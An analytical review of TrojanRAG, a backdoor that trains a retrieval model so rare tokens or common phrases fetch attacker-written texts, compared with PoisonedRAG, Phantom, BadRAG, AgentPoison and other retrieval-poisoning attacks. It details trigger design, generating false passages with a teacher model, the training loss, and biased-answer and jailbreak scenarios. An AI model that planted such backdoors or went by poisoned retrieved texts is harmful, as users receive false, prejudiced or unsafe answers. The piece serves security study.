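# TrojanRAG: backdoor attacks on retrieval-augmented generation systems

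## What is TrojanRAG, and how does it plant a backdoor?

TrojanRAG is an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model answers queries using texts that a search component fetches from a knowledge base. Pengzhou Cheng, Yidong Ding and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published it in May 2024. The attacker trains the search component to return texts the attacker created when a query contains a chosen word or phrase, and leaves the language model unchanged.

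In one TrojanRAG example, the question is who sings "Love Will Find a Way" in the second *Lion King* film. A user who types the plain question gets the right answer, Liz Callaway and Gene Miller. If the meaningless token "cf" appears three times before the question, the answer becomes "Jordan". The language model has the same parameters in both cases, and only the texts it receives along with the question differ.

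### Retrievers and backdoors

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each query, a search model called the retriever picks the k best-matching passages (the "top-k"; TrojanRAG's default is five), and the generator works from the query and those passages. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that one can update the system's knowledge by replacing the index with a newer one. An attacker can also exploit this ability to change the index. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), a study of RAG for programming, lists the knowledge base and the retriever as the two primary attack surfaces. TrojanRAG uses both, and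 the attacker has to supply them.

By default, Cheng and colleagues attack DPR, a retriever that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* and built from two copies of the language model BERT. One copy turns the query into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for each passage. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Because DPR compares learned vectors instead of words, a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can find a passage that uses the word "villain" instead. Whoever trains the two networks therefore controls which passages match a query.

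That training is contrastive. The trainer takes a query, a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that don't (the negatives), and adjusts the networks so that the query's score with the positive rises relative to its scores with the negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues found that a retriever trained on only 1,000 question-passage pairs beat BM25, the standard keyword method.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* examines 14 of these attacks, in which a trigger such as a small sticker-like patch might make a classifier label a dog as a cat. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that yield the attacker's answer. This is easy to count for a classifier, but when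 a system writes sentences, researchers have to decide how much of the attacker's answer must appear in the output, and papers on RAG attacks use different criteria. A backdoor also has to leave performance on ordinary inputs mostly intact, or the owner would notice.

TrojanRAG's backdoor is in the retriever. The trigger changes which texts the retriever returns, and the language model, working normally, produces a false answer from those misleading texts.

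### Three scenarios

Cheng and colleagues sort the uses of the attack by who types the trigger and what it fetches.

In scenario 1, the attacker types the trigger into the query three times. The triggers are rare tokens such as "cf", "mn" and "tq", which ordinary users would hardly ever enter. Each trigger is paired with a type of question and a fixed false answer. "Who" questions lead to "Jordan", "where" questions to "China" and "when" questions to "2024". The same method works on classification, where a triggered film review is labelled "Positive" whatever its tone and a triggered news item is labelled "Sports". An attacker who can query the system could use this to spread false statements under the system's name or to skew statistics compiled from its labels.

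In Scenario 2, the trigger is an ordinary opening such as "Can you tell me" or "I'd like to know", so users who phrase a question that way set off the backdoor without knowing it exists. Cheng and colleagues also use this scenario to produce prejudiced answers. When a question asks which of two people behaved badly, the model names a group defined by age, nationality, race, religion or a similar trait. Ordinary phrases reach more victims than rare tokens do, but they also give the attack more chances to be discovered, because each victim sees the wrong answer and may complain.

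In scenario 3, the attacker plants jailbreaking texts, which are meant to get a language model to produce content it has learned to refuse. A harmful request with a trigger retrieves text that already complies with the request, and the model may continue in the same way. Either the attacker or an unwitting user can supply the trigger. This is a harder test of the attack than getting a false name into a trivia answer, because the attack must overcome the language model's safety training.

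### How the attacker builds it

The attacker first chooses a set of triggers, then takes a random sample of queries from the task under attack, adds a trigger to each and replaces the correct answer with the target answer. For Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, Cheng and colleagues made 1,200 triggered queries, about 2 per cent of the total, to go with 58,293 clean ones.

The attacker next has a second language model, the "teacher", write the planted texts, which support the false answer. Any model can be the teacher; Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4. The teacher receives the question and the target answer and writes several short passages, each inventing a different circumstance that makes the answer look plausible. If the passages don't fit the target answer, the attacker runs the request again, and two or three rounds are usually enough. For Natural Questions, this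 produced five planted texts per triggered query, or 6,000 in all, in a knowledge base of 5.2 million. In the jailbreaking tests, however, the planted texts were conspicuous because they outnumbered the clean ones, at almost 2.5 million to 990,000.

Cheng and colleagues plant five texts rather than one because, they reason, the chance of retrieval follows a binomial distribution, so more texts mean more chances. If each text independently had a 50 per cent chance of being retrieved, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five would be retrieved. That independence is doubtful, because five passages that give the same false answer to the same question will have similar vectors and tend to rank high or low together. A better reason for five may be that it equals the default top-k, so if all the planted texts rank first, they leave no room for a true one.

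The attacker then adds what Cheng and colleagues call a knowledge graph. The teacher model reduces each query, answer and set of passages to a subject, a relation and an object, as in "China will hold the next Olympic Games". The term is loose, since the procedure doesn't link these one-line summaries into a network. A summary containing only the question's topic and the target answer is easier for the retriever to match correctly than a paragraph of invented circumstances. Clean queries get summaries too, which also improves retrieval for them, so any comparison between the doctored system and an untouched one has to allow for that.

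Finally, the attacker trains the retriever on clean and triggered queries together, using genuine texts as the positives for clean queries and the planted texts as the positives for triggered ones. Cheng and colleagues trained with batches of 16 on four consumer-grade graphics cards, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. DPR needed few examples to learn retrieval, so it is unsurprising that it can learn one more association from 1,200 triggered queries.

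### The loss, with an example

The joint training minimises a sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; R(\theta) = R_c(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{T}|} R_p^{\,i}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the retriever's parameters, $R_c$ for the loss on clean queries, $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of triggers and $R_p^{\,i}$ for the loss on queries with trigger i. The $R_c$ term helps conceal the backdoor, because without it the retriever could learn the triggers but get worse at retrieving the right passages for clean queries.

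Each term is a contrastive loss. In the standard form, which Karpukhin and colleagues used for DPR, a query q with one positive $p^+$ and n negatives $p^-_j$ has the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,p^-_j)}}$$

where s is the similarity score. The fraction is the positive's share of the total once every score has gone through the exponential function. As that share approaches one, the loss approaches zero.

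Cheng and colleagues print something slightly different. With M planted texts $p_m$ and K negatives $n_j$, their loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{e^{s(q,p_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(q,n_j)/\tau}}$$

Averaging over M texts makes sense when a query has several positives, and the temperature τ only sets how strongly differences in score count. The denominator, however, leaves out the positive. This may be a notation error, since Cheng and colleagues take their training set-up from DPR, and *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) gives the DPR loss with the positive included. It may also be deliberate. *Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (Yeh, Hong and colleagues, 2021) removed the same term after showing that, in the standard loss, the gradient shrinks once the positive scores well above the negatives, which slows learning, especially with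 small batches. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, with batches of 32, removing the term raised accuracy from 56.8 to 61.5 per cent.

An invented example shows what the training does. Take the standard form at temperature 1, and a triggered query for which the planted text scores 2 and three unrelated texts score 1 each. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+3e^{1}} \approx 0.74$$

Training then lifts the planted text's score to 6 and leaves the others where they were:

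$$-\log\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+3e^{1}} \approx 0.02$$

The planted text's share has gone from 48 to 98 per cent, and there is almost nothing left to gain. (The printed form would give 0.10 and then −3.90. It has no floor at zero, so the training would go on pushing the scores apart.)

Now suppose that the knowledge base also holds a true passage that scores 5, with or without the trigger.

| Text | Triggered query, before training | Triggered query, after training | Clean query, after training |
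|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| True passage | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each unrelated text | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the triggered query, the planted text now outscores the true passage 6 to 5. On the clean query, it still scores lower, 2 to 5. The planted text's vector is the same for every query, so the difference must come from the query's vector. If q is the clean query's vector and δ is the shift the trigger causes, then the triggered query's vector is q + δ. On the triggered query, the planted text p scores q·p + δ·p = 2 + 4, and the true passage t scores q·t + δ·t = 5 + 0. The retriever has learned to shift the query's vector towards the planted texts only when the trigger is present. The clean loss keeps q close to t.

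With one planted text scoring 6, the true passage would still rank second, within the top five, so the language model would receive both. Five planted texts scoring 6 push the true passage to sixth, so the model doesn't receive it.

### Are the backdoors "orthogonal"?

The example sets δ·t to zero to simplify the arithmetic, which puts the shift at a right angle (orthogonal) to the true passage's vector. Cheng and colleagues make a much broader claim about orthogonality. They say their training optimises the backdoors orthogonally, each in its own subspace of the parameters, and that this is why several backdoors and the normal search function can share one retriever "without any interference".

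In backdoor research, "orthogonal" has a fairly definite meaning. It describes gradients, the directions in which each task would move the model's parameters during training. Zhang and colleagues and *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) both use it this way. If the gradient for a trigger is perpendicular to the gradient for clean queries, a small step towards learning the trigger leaves the clean loss practically unchanged. If this were true of TrojanRAG, it would be a good explanation of a backdoor without side effects.

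The training objective gives no reason to think the gradients are orthogonal. It is a plain sum of losses, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, whatever the angles between them. Enforcing orthogonality would require penalising overlap between the gradients, or removing from each gradient the part that lies along the others, and the objective does neither. Cheng and colleagues come close to conceding this in their list of limitations, where they leave the use of gradient orthogonality to future research.

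An appendix contains a proof, but it has several gaps. It starts from the premise that queries from different backdoors have zero covariance because the samples are independent. But independent samples have zero covariance even when they come from the same backdoor, and this is a fact about the inputs, not the gradients. The proof then defines each training step as a move along the part of one task's gradient that is orthogonal to all the others. This is the stripping procedure just described, so the proof assumes the property it was meant to establish.

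It also assumes that every task's loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, but the loss of a neural network such as BERT is not convex in its parameters. The argument also needs the learning rates, the sizes of the successive steps, to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, two conditions from the theory of stochastic approximation. The schedule in the appendix rises linearly to a peak rate and then falls linearly to zero at step N, so the rates add up to N/2 times the peak. At the peak that Cheng and colleagues used, 0.00002, a run of 100,000 steps would give a sum of 1. No choice of N meets both conditions, because the sum of the rates is finite for any finite N, and if N grows without limit, so does the sum of the squares, which is roughly N/3 times the square of the peak.

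The attack worked in tests despite these problems, and people train neural networks successfully every day without a convergence proof. But the problems weaken the explanation of why it works, and the only remaining support for that explanation is a set of plots. Cheng and colleagues took the vectors of queries with their retrieved texts, reduced them to two dimensions by principal component analysis, and found that each trigger forms its own cluster, away from the clean queries. This is fair evidence that the retriever tells the triggers apart, but contrastive training would produce that separation anyway. It also doesn't show that the clusters are orthogonal, since two clusters can be distinct at an angle of ten degrees. A two-dimensional plot couldn't show orthogonality for the whole set, because three triggers and the clean queries would need four mutually perpendicular directions and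 a plane has only two.

Zhang and colleagues tested for orthogonality directly. They ran a batch of 1,024 clean and backdoored images through each classifier, averaged the gradients for each kind and computed the angle between the two averages, counting about 70 degrees as orthogonal in practice. At the end of training, the angle was 79 degrees for BadNets, which uses a sticker-like trigger, but only 43 degrees for an attack triggered by combinations of normal image features. The second attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time, with 92 per cent accuracy on clean images, so a backdoor can evidently work well without its gradients being orthogonal to the clean ones. Cheng and colleagues report no such angle for TrojanRAG.

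The researchers also report that the triggers are largely interchangeable, which fits poorly with the idea of separate subspaces. One trigger can replace another and still bring up the false answer, and so can triggers that were not in the original set. They attribute this to "semantic consistency" and present it as a strength of the attack, which it is for the attacker. But if unfamiliar triggers also work, the backdoors probably have a good deal in common, or else the planted texts match their questions so closely that the exact trigger matters less than the theory suggests.

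## What must the attacker control, and how does TrojanRAG differ from PoisonedRAG?

To use TrojanRAG, an attacker must train a retriever, add texts to a knowledge base and get someone to adopt both. Cheng and colleagues expect the attacker to publish them on a third-party model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face, as a way to update a language model's knowledge. Unsuspecting users then download them and connect them to their own model. The attacker does not need access to that model's architecture, parameters or gradients.

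Cheng and colleagues give several reasons for not attacking the language model itself. Companies offer many models only through an interface that hides the parameters, training a backdoor into a large model is expensive, security reviewers may look for one, and later updates can erase it. A backdoor in the retriever stays in place when the victim switches to a newer language model.

The main constraint, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the planted texts must already be in the collection the retriever searches. They leave attacks in open settings, such as web search, to future work. If a victim downloads only the retriever and uses it to search other documents, the trigger still shifts the query's vector, but there are no planted texts to find. If the victim keeps the knowledge base but searches it with a different retriever, the planted texts may still come up because they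 are about the questions people ask, but the trigger will not affect whether they do.

The attack also requires someone to type the trigger. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) consider only attacks that ordinary users set off by accident, because they think an attacker has little interest in forcing an output from their own query. That objection applies to TrojanRAG's first scenario, though less so when the attacker aims to skew a large batch of labels.

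### PoisonedRAG adds texts and nothing else

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) does not modify the retriever. The attacker chooses some target questions and a false answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", then adds a few texts per question to the knowledge base. The attacker can't read the rest of the knowledge base or query the language model. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters, as anyone would if the system used a public retriever. In the black-box version, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and can't query the retriever.

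Each planted text must have a vector close enough to the question's to reach the top-k, and it must lead the language model to give the false answer when the model sees that text alone. These conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore write the misleading part of each text first, then add a part that makes the text more similar to the question while still producing the false answer.

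With five malicious texts per target question, PoisonedRAG made the system give the attacker's answer 90 per cent of the time, in a knowledge base of millions of texts. Its black-box version succeeded 97 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, where the knowledge base held 2,681,468 clean texts.

The black-box result shows that an attack can work without training the retriever, but training lets the attacker control when the planted texts appear. Without it, a planted passage about the Olympic Games resembles a question about the Olympic Games whether or not the question contains the trigger "cf". PoisonedRAG aims to give its false answer to everyone who asks the target question, including an owner who is checking the system. With TrojanRAG, an owner who asks the same question without the trigger should get the right answer.

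Training may not fully achieve this separation. Cheng and colleagues describe the negatives as irrelevant texts drawn at random from the original knowledge base, so training can push a planted text away from the clean version of its question only indirectly, through the clean loss.

Even with a trigger, the attacker also has to predict the questions to be confident of success, just as with PoisonedRAG, because only the queries the attacker sampled have their own planted texts. Any other triggered question might retrieve a text written for a different "who" question, but the language model would then have to take "Jordan" from a passage about another subject.

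### Triggers that work on an untouched retriever

Three other attacks from 2024 have triggers but don't retrain the retriever. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same month as TrojanRAG, needs only one planted document. Its trigger is a word or name that users would naturally type, such as "LeBron James", and the rest of the query can be about anything.

Any word added to a query shifts the query's vector, even in a clean retriever. Phantom's attacker searches for a passage p that takes advantage of this shift, by minimising

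$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(q_i,p) - s(q_i \oplus t,\,p)\big]$$

where the $q_i$ are ordinary queries and $q_i \oplus t$ is the same query with the trigger t added. If the score is a dot product and the trigger shifts query i by $\delta_i$, each bracket equals $-\delta_i \cdot p$. The search therefore looks for a passage whose vector points in the direction in which the trigger already moves queries. TrojanRAG works the other way round: the wording of the planted texts is fixed, and the attacker trains the retriever until the shift points towards them.

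Phantom's attacker thus depends on how the retriever already responds to the trigger, so Chaudhari and colleagues had to study which triggers would work. Repeating the trigger in the document never got the document into the top-k results. The attacker also starts with access to the parameters of both the retriever and the language model, although they later made the attack work on Nvidia's Chat with RTX without knowing how that system was built.

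In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) extend the trigger to a whole topic. They collect keywords associated with, say, a political party, and optimise passages to match queries containing those words and score low on other queries. Because no single passage matches every keyword well, they make separate passages and merge the similar ones. Ten passages, 0.04 per cent of the collection, were enough for a 98.2 per cent retrieval rate. The planted passages raised GPT-4's refusal rate on targeted queries from 0.01 to 74.6 per cent in one test, and the rate of negative answers from 0.22 to 72 per cent in another. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters but no information about the language model.

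Xue and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG fails when a user rewords the target question. This is probably too strong, since a dense retriever maps questions with similar meanings to similar vectors. They argue more convincingly that a stored answer to one question is of little use against an open request such as "Analyze Trump's immigration policy".

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) targets agents, language models that carry out tasks and look up records of earlier ones. The attacker optimises the trigger so that any instruction containing it falls in a distinct region of the vector space and matches the planted records. Chen and colleagues report an average success rate above 80 per cent on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, with less than 0.1 per cent of the records poisoned. Ordinary users are unlikely to type such a trigger, so the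 attacker must find a way to get it into the instruction. Researchers disagree about how much the attacker must know. Chen and colleagues say their triggers transfer well from one retriever's model to another, while Clop and Teglia say the attack requires access to the retriever's model because nobody has observed such transfer.

### Was TrojanRAG the first?

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024), first posted under another title, described a backdoored retriever three months before TrojanRAG, which Cheng and colleagues call, to the best of their knowledge, "the first pipeline to utilize RAG vulnerabilities to backdoor LLMs". Long, Deng and colleagues used grammatical mistakes as the trigger. They introduced realistic mistakes into both the question and its correct passage in 20 per cent of the retriever's training pairs, so that the retriever learned to match ungrammatical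 questions with ungrammatical passages. They then introduced mistakes into 10,000 of the collection's 21 million passages, which stood in for the attacker's texts.

These passages don't have to be about the question. In one example, a badly phrased query about the height of a *Harry Potter* actor retrieves an advertisement for a skirt. At least one planted passage reached the top five results for 19 per cent of questions with mistakes on Natural Questions and 52 per cent on SQuAD, another question-answering collection, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of error-free questions. Long and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the passage was retrieved and didn't test what a language model would do with it.

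The claim to be first is therefore defensible only in the narrow sense that TrojanRAG combines a trigger in the retriever with changes to the language model's answers. Long and colleagues had such a trigger but attacked only retrieval, and PoisonedRAG changed the answers without a trigger. Cheng and colleagues cite both papers only in passing, Long and colleagues as an example of the spread of harmful content and PoisonedRAG in a sentence about updates that remove backdoors. They discuss neither as an attack on retrieval. Their experiments also omit these two attacks, the most similar to TrojanRAG, and compare it instead with a clean RAG system and a backdoor placed in the prompt.

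Later in 2024, Clop and Teglia did compare a backdoored retriever with planted texts alone. In their attack, the victim fine-tunes a retriever on the attacker's dataset, which links a topic to one planted document. That document contains instructions to the language model, such as an instruction to promote a delivery service. On a small medical collection, planted texts alone put a malicious document in first place for 14 per cent of queries about nutrition, and the backdoor did so for 97 per cent. For Alzheimer's disease, a narrower topic that is easy to identify by name, the backdoor had nearly no advantage when the system retrieved 20 texts. Planted texts alone reached 99 per cent, and the backdoor reached 100.

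Fine-tuning on the poisoned data also made the retriever slightly more precise on ordinary queries, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have seen an improvement. But the attack could fail even when a planted text ranked first. With ten retrieved texts and Vicuna as the language model, the backdoor attack worked on only 17 per cent of the Alzheimer's queries, slightly below the 19 per cent for planted texts alone.

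### An attack without planted texts

The attack in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) does not alter the knowledge base. The victim downloads a backdoored retriever and uses it to search a clean collection. The paper studies agentic search, in which a language model writes its own search queries, reads the results and searches again until it has an answer. Because the user's original question accompanies every search, a trigger in that question affects every round.

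In one version of the attack, the retriever learns to return irrelevant passages when the query contains a trigger, which was "author", "how" or "##". Xu and colleagues tested it with two retrievers on 1,000 questions from each of two collections, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Triggers cut F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without a trigger, the backdoored retrievers stayed within 1.92 points of the originals. On 90 questions that already contained the word "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. Such questions make up 0.8 per cent of TriviaQA.

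A second version promotes one existing document. Xu and colleagues chose the article on Pavia Cathedral, which appeared among the top three results in every round for at least 99.8 per cent of triggered questions. A third version prolongs the search, and its strongest setting raised the number of rounds by 78 to 88 per cent.

An attacker who doesn't plant texts can't choose the model's answer. The retriever can leave out the evidence that Liz Callaway sang a song, but it can't make the model say "Jordan" unless some document in the collection supports that answer. The attacker also needs to know roughly what the collection contains, because the training uses documents from it.

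| Attack | What the attacker changes | What activates it | Which queries it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Knowledge base | The target question | Questions chosen in advance |
| Phantom, Chaudhari and colleagues | Knowledge base (one document) | A natural word or name | Any query containing it |
| BadRAG, Xue and colleagues | Knowledge base | Keywords of a topic | Queries that use those keywords |
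| AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues | Agent's memory or knowledge base | An optimised trigger | Any instruction containing it |
| Grammar backdoor, Long and colleagues | Retriever's training data and knowledge base | Grammatical errors | Ungrammatical queries on any subject |
| Topic backdoor, Clop and Teglia | Retriever's training data and knowledge base (one document) | A topic | Queries about that topic |
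| TrojanRAG, Cheng and colleagues | Retriever and knowledge base | A rare token or common phrase | Triggered questions with planted texts |
| Backdoor in the Loop, Xu and colleagues | Retriever | A chosen word or token | Any query containing it |

### How realistic is it?

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, say that assuming an attacker can modify the retriever is often unrealistic, and they leave such attacks out of their benchmark. Zou and colleagues had already pointed out that a retriever is hard to compromise when it comes from a company such as Google or Meta. Clop and Teglia make a similar objection to the attack by Long and colleagues, which they say requires the victim to adopt the attacker's model and the attacker to then have edit access to the victim's knowledge base.

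Xu and colleagues reply that people commonly reuse public retrievers because training one is expensive. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists community-tuned variants of well-known retrievers with tens of thousands of downloads. This partly answers the point about large companies, since a victim may choose a Google or Meta model but download a stranger's fine-tuned version of it. However, download counts don't show how many of these variants are used in working systems.

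The knowledge base can be the harder part to reach. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. But Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can copy collections of scientific papers or official documentation but not change them, so they describe PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and the grammar attack as potentially difficult to carry out. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, a 2026 conference paper, also calls attacks tailored to particular queries unrealistic, because the attacker would have to monitor conversations and insert texts in real time. This objection applies less to PoisonedRAG, whose attacker chooses the questions beforehand and so doesn't need to monitor conversations.

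TrojanRAG is open to both objections because the attacker must control both the retriever and the knowledge base. The evidence about downloaded retrievers supports the attack by Xu and colleagues better than TrojanRAG, since most people who download a retriever presumably want to search their own documents. TrojanRAG is most plausible when one supplier provides both parts, as with a ready-made search package for a specialist field or a contractor who builds a company's whole system. Such a supplier could plant false texts without a backdoor, but the trigger would help the system pass the customer's tests.

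Surveys now list TrojanRAG alongside PoisonedRAG, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) used both as starting points for its literature search. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classifies TrojanRAG as exploitation of retrieved context, not as manipulation of the retriever. This has some logic, because the language model goes wrong only through the texts it receives, but it obscures the fact that the trigger is in the retriever's parameters. A system owner who saw TrojanRAG only as a problem of bad texts might search the knowledge base for them and never ask where the retriever came from. Deleting the texts would stop the false answers but leave the backdoor in place, and the attacker could use it again by getting suitable new texts into the knowledge base.

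## How well does TrojanRAG work?

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack in 2024 on eight datasets. Four contain factual questions: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Two test classification, with SST-2 using film reviews labelled positive or negative and AG News using news items in four categories. The researchers used BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, to test for prejudiced answers, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to test jailbreaking. The language models were Vicuna, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, and a smaller test included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The retriever was DPR unless otherwise stated, but the researchers also tried two newer ones, BGE-Large and UAE-Large. The results cover only language models from 2024 or earlier, which newer models have since replaced.

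In the first six datasets, the number of planted texts was only 0.1 to 1.8 per cent of the number of clean texts.

### Two ways to count a success

Cheng and colleagues score each output y′ against the attacker's target answer y in two ways. The exact matching rate (EMR) is the share of outputs that contain the whole target. The keyword matching rate (KMR) gives partial credit, using the longest common subsequence (LCS) of output and target:

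$$\text{EMR} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(y \text{ appears in } y')\big], \qquad \text{KMR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{LCS}(y', y)}{\text{length}(y)}\right]$$

A common subsequence keeps the order of the items but allows gaps between them. The formula doesn't specify whether the items are words or characters, but KMR seems to count characters, or at least pieces of words. If it counted whole words, a one-word target such as "Jordan" would score either 0 or 1, and KMR and EMR would nearly always agree. But with clean RAG, which has no planted texts and no backdoor, Vicuna scored 45.73 KMR and only 5.00 EMR against the attacker's targets on Natural Questions.

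If so, a correct answer can get a high KMR by accident. "Liz Callaway and Gene Miller" would score 33 per cent against "Jordan", because it contains an "a" followed by an "n", two of the six letters. "2022" would score 75 per cent against "2024", because it has three of the four digits. One correct answer about the Sangamon River ends "in Cass County, Illinois, where it joins the Illinois River", which would score 80 per cent against "China", because it contains C, h, i and n in that order. These three correct answers would average 63 KMR and 0 EMR. Longer outputs also tend to score higher, because they have more letters to match. EMR is much more informative, so the figures below are EMR unless stated otherwise.

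### Results on triggered queries

The table gives Vicuna's results. The in-context backdoor is a simpler attack that works through the prompt and leaves the retriever alone.

| Dataset | Clean RAG | In-context backdoor | TrojanRAG, rare tokens | TrojanRAG, ordinary phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.00 | 14.50 | 90.00 | 89.00 |
| WebQuestions | 6.66 | 3.33 | 74.76 | 90.00 |
| HotpotQA | 4.29 | 15.23 | 75.00 | 60.93 |
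| MS MARCO | 5.66 | 14.00 | 80.33 | 74.33 |
| SST-2 | 5.33 | 10.00 | 98.66 | 97.00 |
| AG News | 1.02 | 3.60 | 86.27 | 70.69 |

The attack worked on all four 7-billion-parameter models. With rare tokens as triggers, its success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 76.50 per cent for Gemma to 90.00 per cent for Vicuna. It was less successful on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, particularly with ordinary phrases as triggers, which succeeded between 60.93 and 66.79 per cent of the time. An attack that succeeds on most questions that happen to begin with "Can you tell me" would still be a serious problem.

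Some of these figures are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Every EMR for triggered Natural Questions queries is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of 200 queries. If so, the difference between 90.00 and 89.00 would be two answers. The ordinary-phrase results on WebQuestions are consistent with a test of only 30 queries, so 90.00 would mean 27 out of 30, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

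With ChatGLM, clean RAG gave the attacker's answer to 57.00 per cent of the Natural Questions queries, compared with 1.50 to 5.00 per cent for the other three models. Nothing in the set-up explains this difference, and the 57.00 per cent figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, the attack added only 26.5 percentage points with ChatGLM on this dataset.

Cheng and colleagues report that TrojanRAG improves EMR by more than 80 per cent on average over the in-context backdoor. Subtracting the in-context backdoor's score from each of their 24 rare-token results gives an average gain of about 62 points. Gemma lowers the average because the in-context backdoor worked fairly well on it, reaching 75.40 on AG News compared with 85.75 for TrojanRAG.

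These success rates also cover only questions the attacker had prepared for, so they don't measure how often a trigger would work on other questions.

### Results on clean queries

For queries without a trigger, EMR measures agreement with the correct answer, and the backdoored system should score about as well as clean RAG. The two systems were within three points of each other in 42 of 48 comparisons across four models, six datasets and two kinds of trigger. On Natural Questions, Vicuna scored 41.99 with clean RAG, 39.29 with the rare-token backdoor and 43.78 with the ordinary-phrase one. The in-context backdoor cut its score to 17.36.

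The largest exception was ChatGLM on SST-2, where its score fell from 97.14 to 85.86 with rare tokens. An owner who tested the system on film reviews would probably notice that drop. Gemma lost 6.16 points on Natural Questions with ordinary phrases but gained 7.41 on SST-2 with rare tokens. The rare-token backdoor lowered the Natural Questions scores of all four models by 1.15 to 4.02 points, and the ordinary-phrase backdoor lowered all four WebQuestions scores by 2.01 to 3.60.

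Cheng and colleagues credit the joint training for the good results on clean queries, but the one-line summaries they added for those queries may have offset some of the backdoor's damage.

The clean results are also weak evidence of whether the system answers the attacked questions correctly once the trigger is removed. Only about 2 per cent of the Natural Questions queries were attacked, so even if the clean test had included all of them and the system had got every one wrong, the overall score would have dropped by less than one point. Cheng and colleagues give individual examples of the same question with and without a trigger, but they don't report a success rate for such pairs.

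### Reasoning, more results and larger models

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, generally made the attack more successful. On Natural Questions with rare tokens, it raised EMR from 90.00 to 96.50 for Vicuna and from 89.50 to 93.50 for LLaMA-2. With ordinary phrases, it lowered EMR slightly for Vicuna and by 5.5 points for LLaMA-2. When the prompt also contained worked examples, all four results were higher than without chain-of-thought, ranging from 90.50 to 96.00. This isn't very surprising, because if all the texts the model is given support the same false answer, careful reasoning from them leads to that answer.

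Retrieving more texts helped the attack at first and then weakened it, probably because the attack planted only five texts per question. The two newer retrievers led to better answers to clean queries but also made the backdoor more effective. The more capable models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also did better on clean queries but were still vulnerable to triggered ones in these tests.

### Bias and jailbreaking

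Vicuna and LLaMA-2 gave the attacker's prejudiced answer to 94 per cent of bias questions that contained the trigger, on average, and the expected answer to 92 per cent of those that didn't.

The jailbreaking results varied much more. Across five models, EMR was 15 to 61 per cent when the attacker supplied the trigger and 9 to 69 per cent when a user did. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 29 to 92 per cent of the outputs harmful in the first case and 24 to 90 per cent in the second. LLaMA-2 and ChatGLM resisted better than Vicuna and Gemma. Without a trigger, the models refused more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests, partly because Cheng and colleagues had paired the clean versions of these requests with refusals as their matching texts.

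Half the queries in the bias and jailbreaking datasets were poisoned, compared with at most 6.2 per cent in the other six. The bias knowledge base had 58,500 planted texts and as many clean ones, and most of the texts in the jailbreaking knowledge base were planted. Anyone who read a few entries at random would find the attack. The results show that language models of that period often followed harmful or prejudiced texts they were given, but they give little evidence about whether an attacker could deliver such texts unnoticed.

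### The missing comparison

Neither baseline includes planted texts, so TrojanRAG's high scores reflect the combined effect of the planted texts and the trained retriever. Testing the same planted texts with an untouched retriever would separate the two effects. PoisonedRAG is close to that test, and its black-box version had already done at least as well on Natural Questions, though with different models and planted texts.

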